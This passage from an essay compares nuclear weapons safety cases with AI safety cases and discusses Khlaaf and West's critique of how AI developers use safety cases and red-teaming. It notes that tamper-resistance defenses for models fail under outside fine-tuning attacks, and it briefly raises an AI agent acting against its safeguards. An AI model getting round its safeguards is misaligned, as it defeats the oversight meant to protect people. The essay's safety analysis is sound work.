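In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs for the most advanced models. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulators in other industries use safety cases to decide whether to approve a system. Sandia's engineers make a case of the same form for a weapon.

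Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of borrowing such terms without the assurance behind them. Their main concern is military AI, but the argument applies more widely. In established practice, somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case must then show that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West criticize Google DeepMind's safety framework for using safety cases to set the limit. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because developers don't define the term or say what probability they would accept.

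Khlaaf and West make the same complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers often use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model. This helps find faults but cannot show how safe the model is in any particular job. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

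The comparison with weapons supports much of this. Before Walske's 1968 letter, engineers could call a weapon safe to "one in a million" without agreeing on what that figure measured. AI developers don't have a figure at all. Khlaaf and West reproduce an industrial scale whose strictest level allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Showing by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a system meets that level would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and no result for tamper-resistant models comes close to that.

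Other parts of their argument fit the history less well. Khlaaf and West say that American safety limits have largely come from broad democratic deliberation, and they want the same for AI. That may be the right approach, but Walske set the limits for nuclear weapons in a letter, based on his own judgment of what the public would accept. Sandia's engineers also never measured the probabilities they claimed. A safety case without measured probabilities can therefore still be serious if it rests on something as dependable as the temperature at which a capacitor fails.

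Khlaaf and West also dismiss worries about what AI systems might intend as speculative. They are right that nobody can yet verify claims about AI systems' intentions. But if an agent might act against its safeguards, a safety case that omitted this possibility would cover only accidents.

A safety case for a training run is also difficult to make because the system does not exist yet. Weapon designers can look up how a material behaves before they build anything, but AI developers have no such reference for the abilities or goals a new model will acquire. Before training, they can offer evidence about earlier models and about what the new one will be able to access during training, and they would need to revise the case as results came in.

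Research on tamper resistance shows why AI developers also need something like Sandia's separation of assessors from designers. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that researchers often report that their own defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. The best of these defenses withstood only several hundred steps when other people tested them. *Deep Ignorance* also reports a developer's own test, in which the models withstood 10,000 steps, although the developers have published the models so that others can test them.
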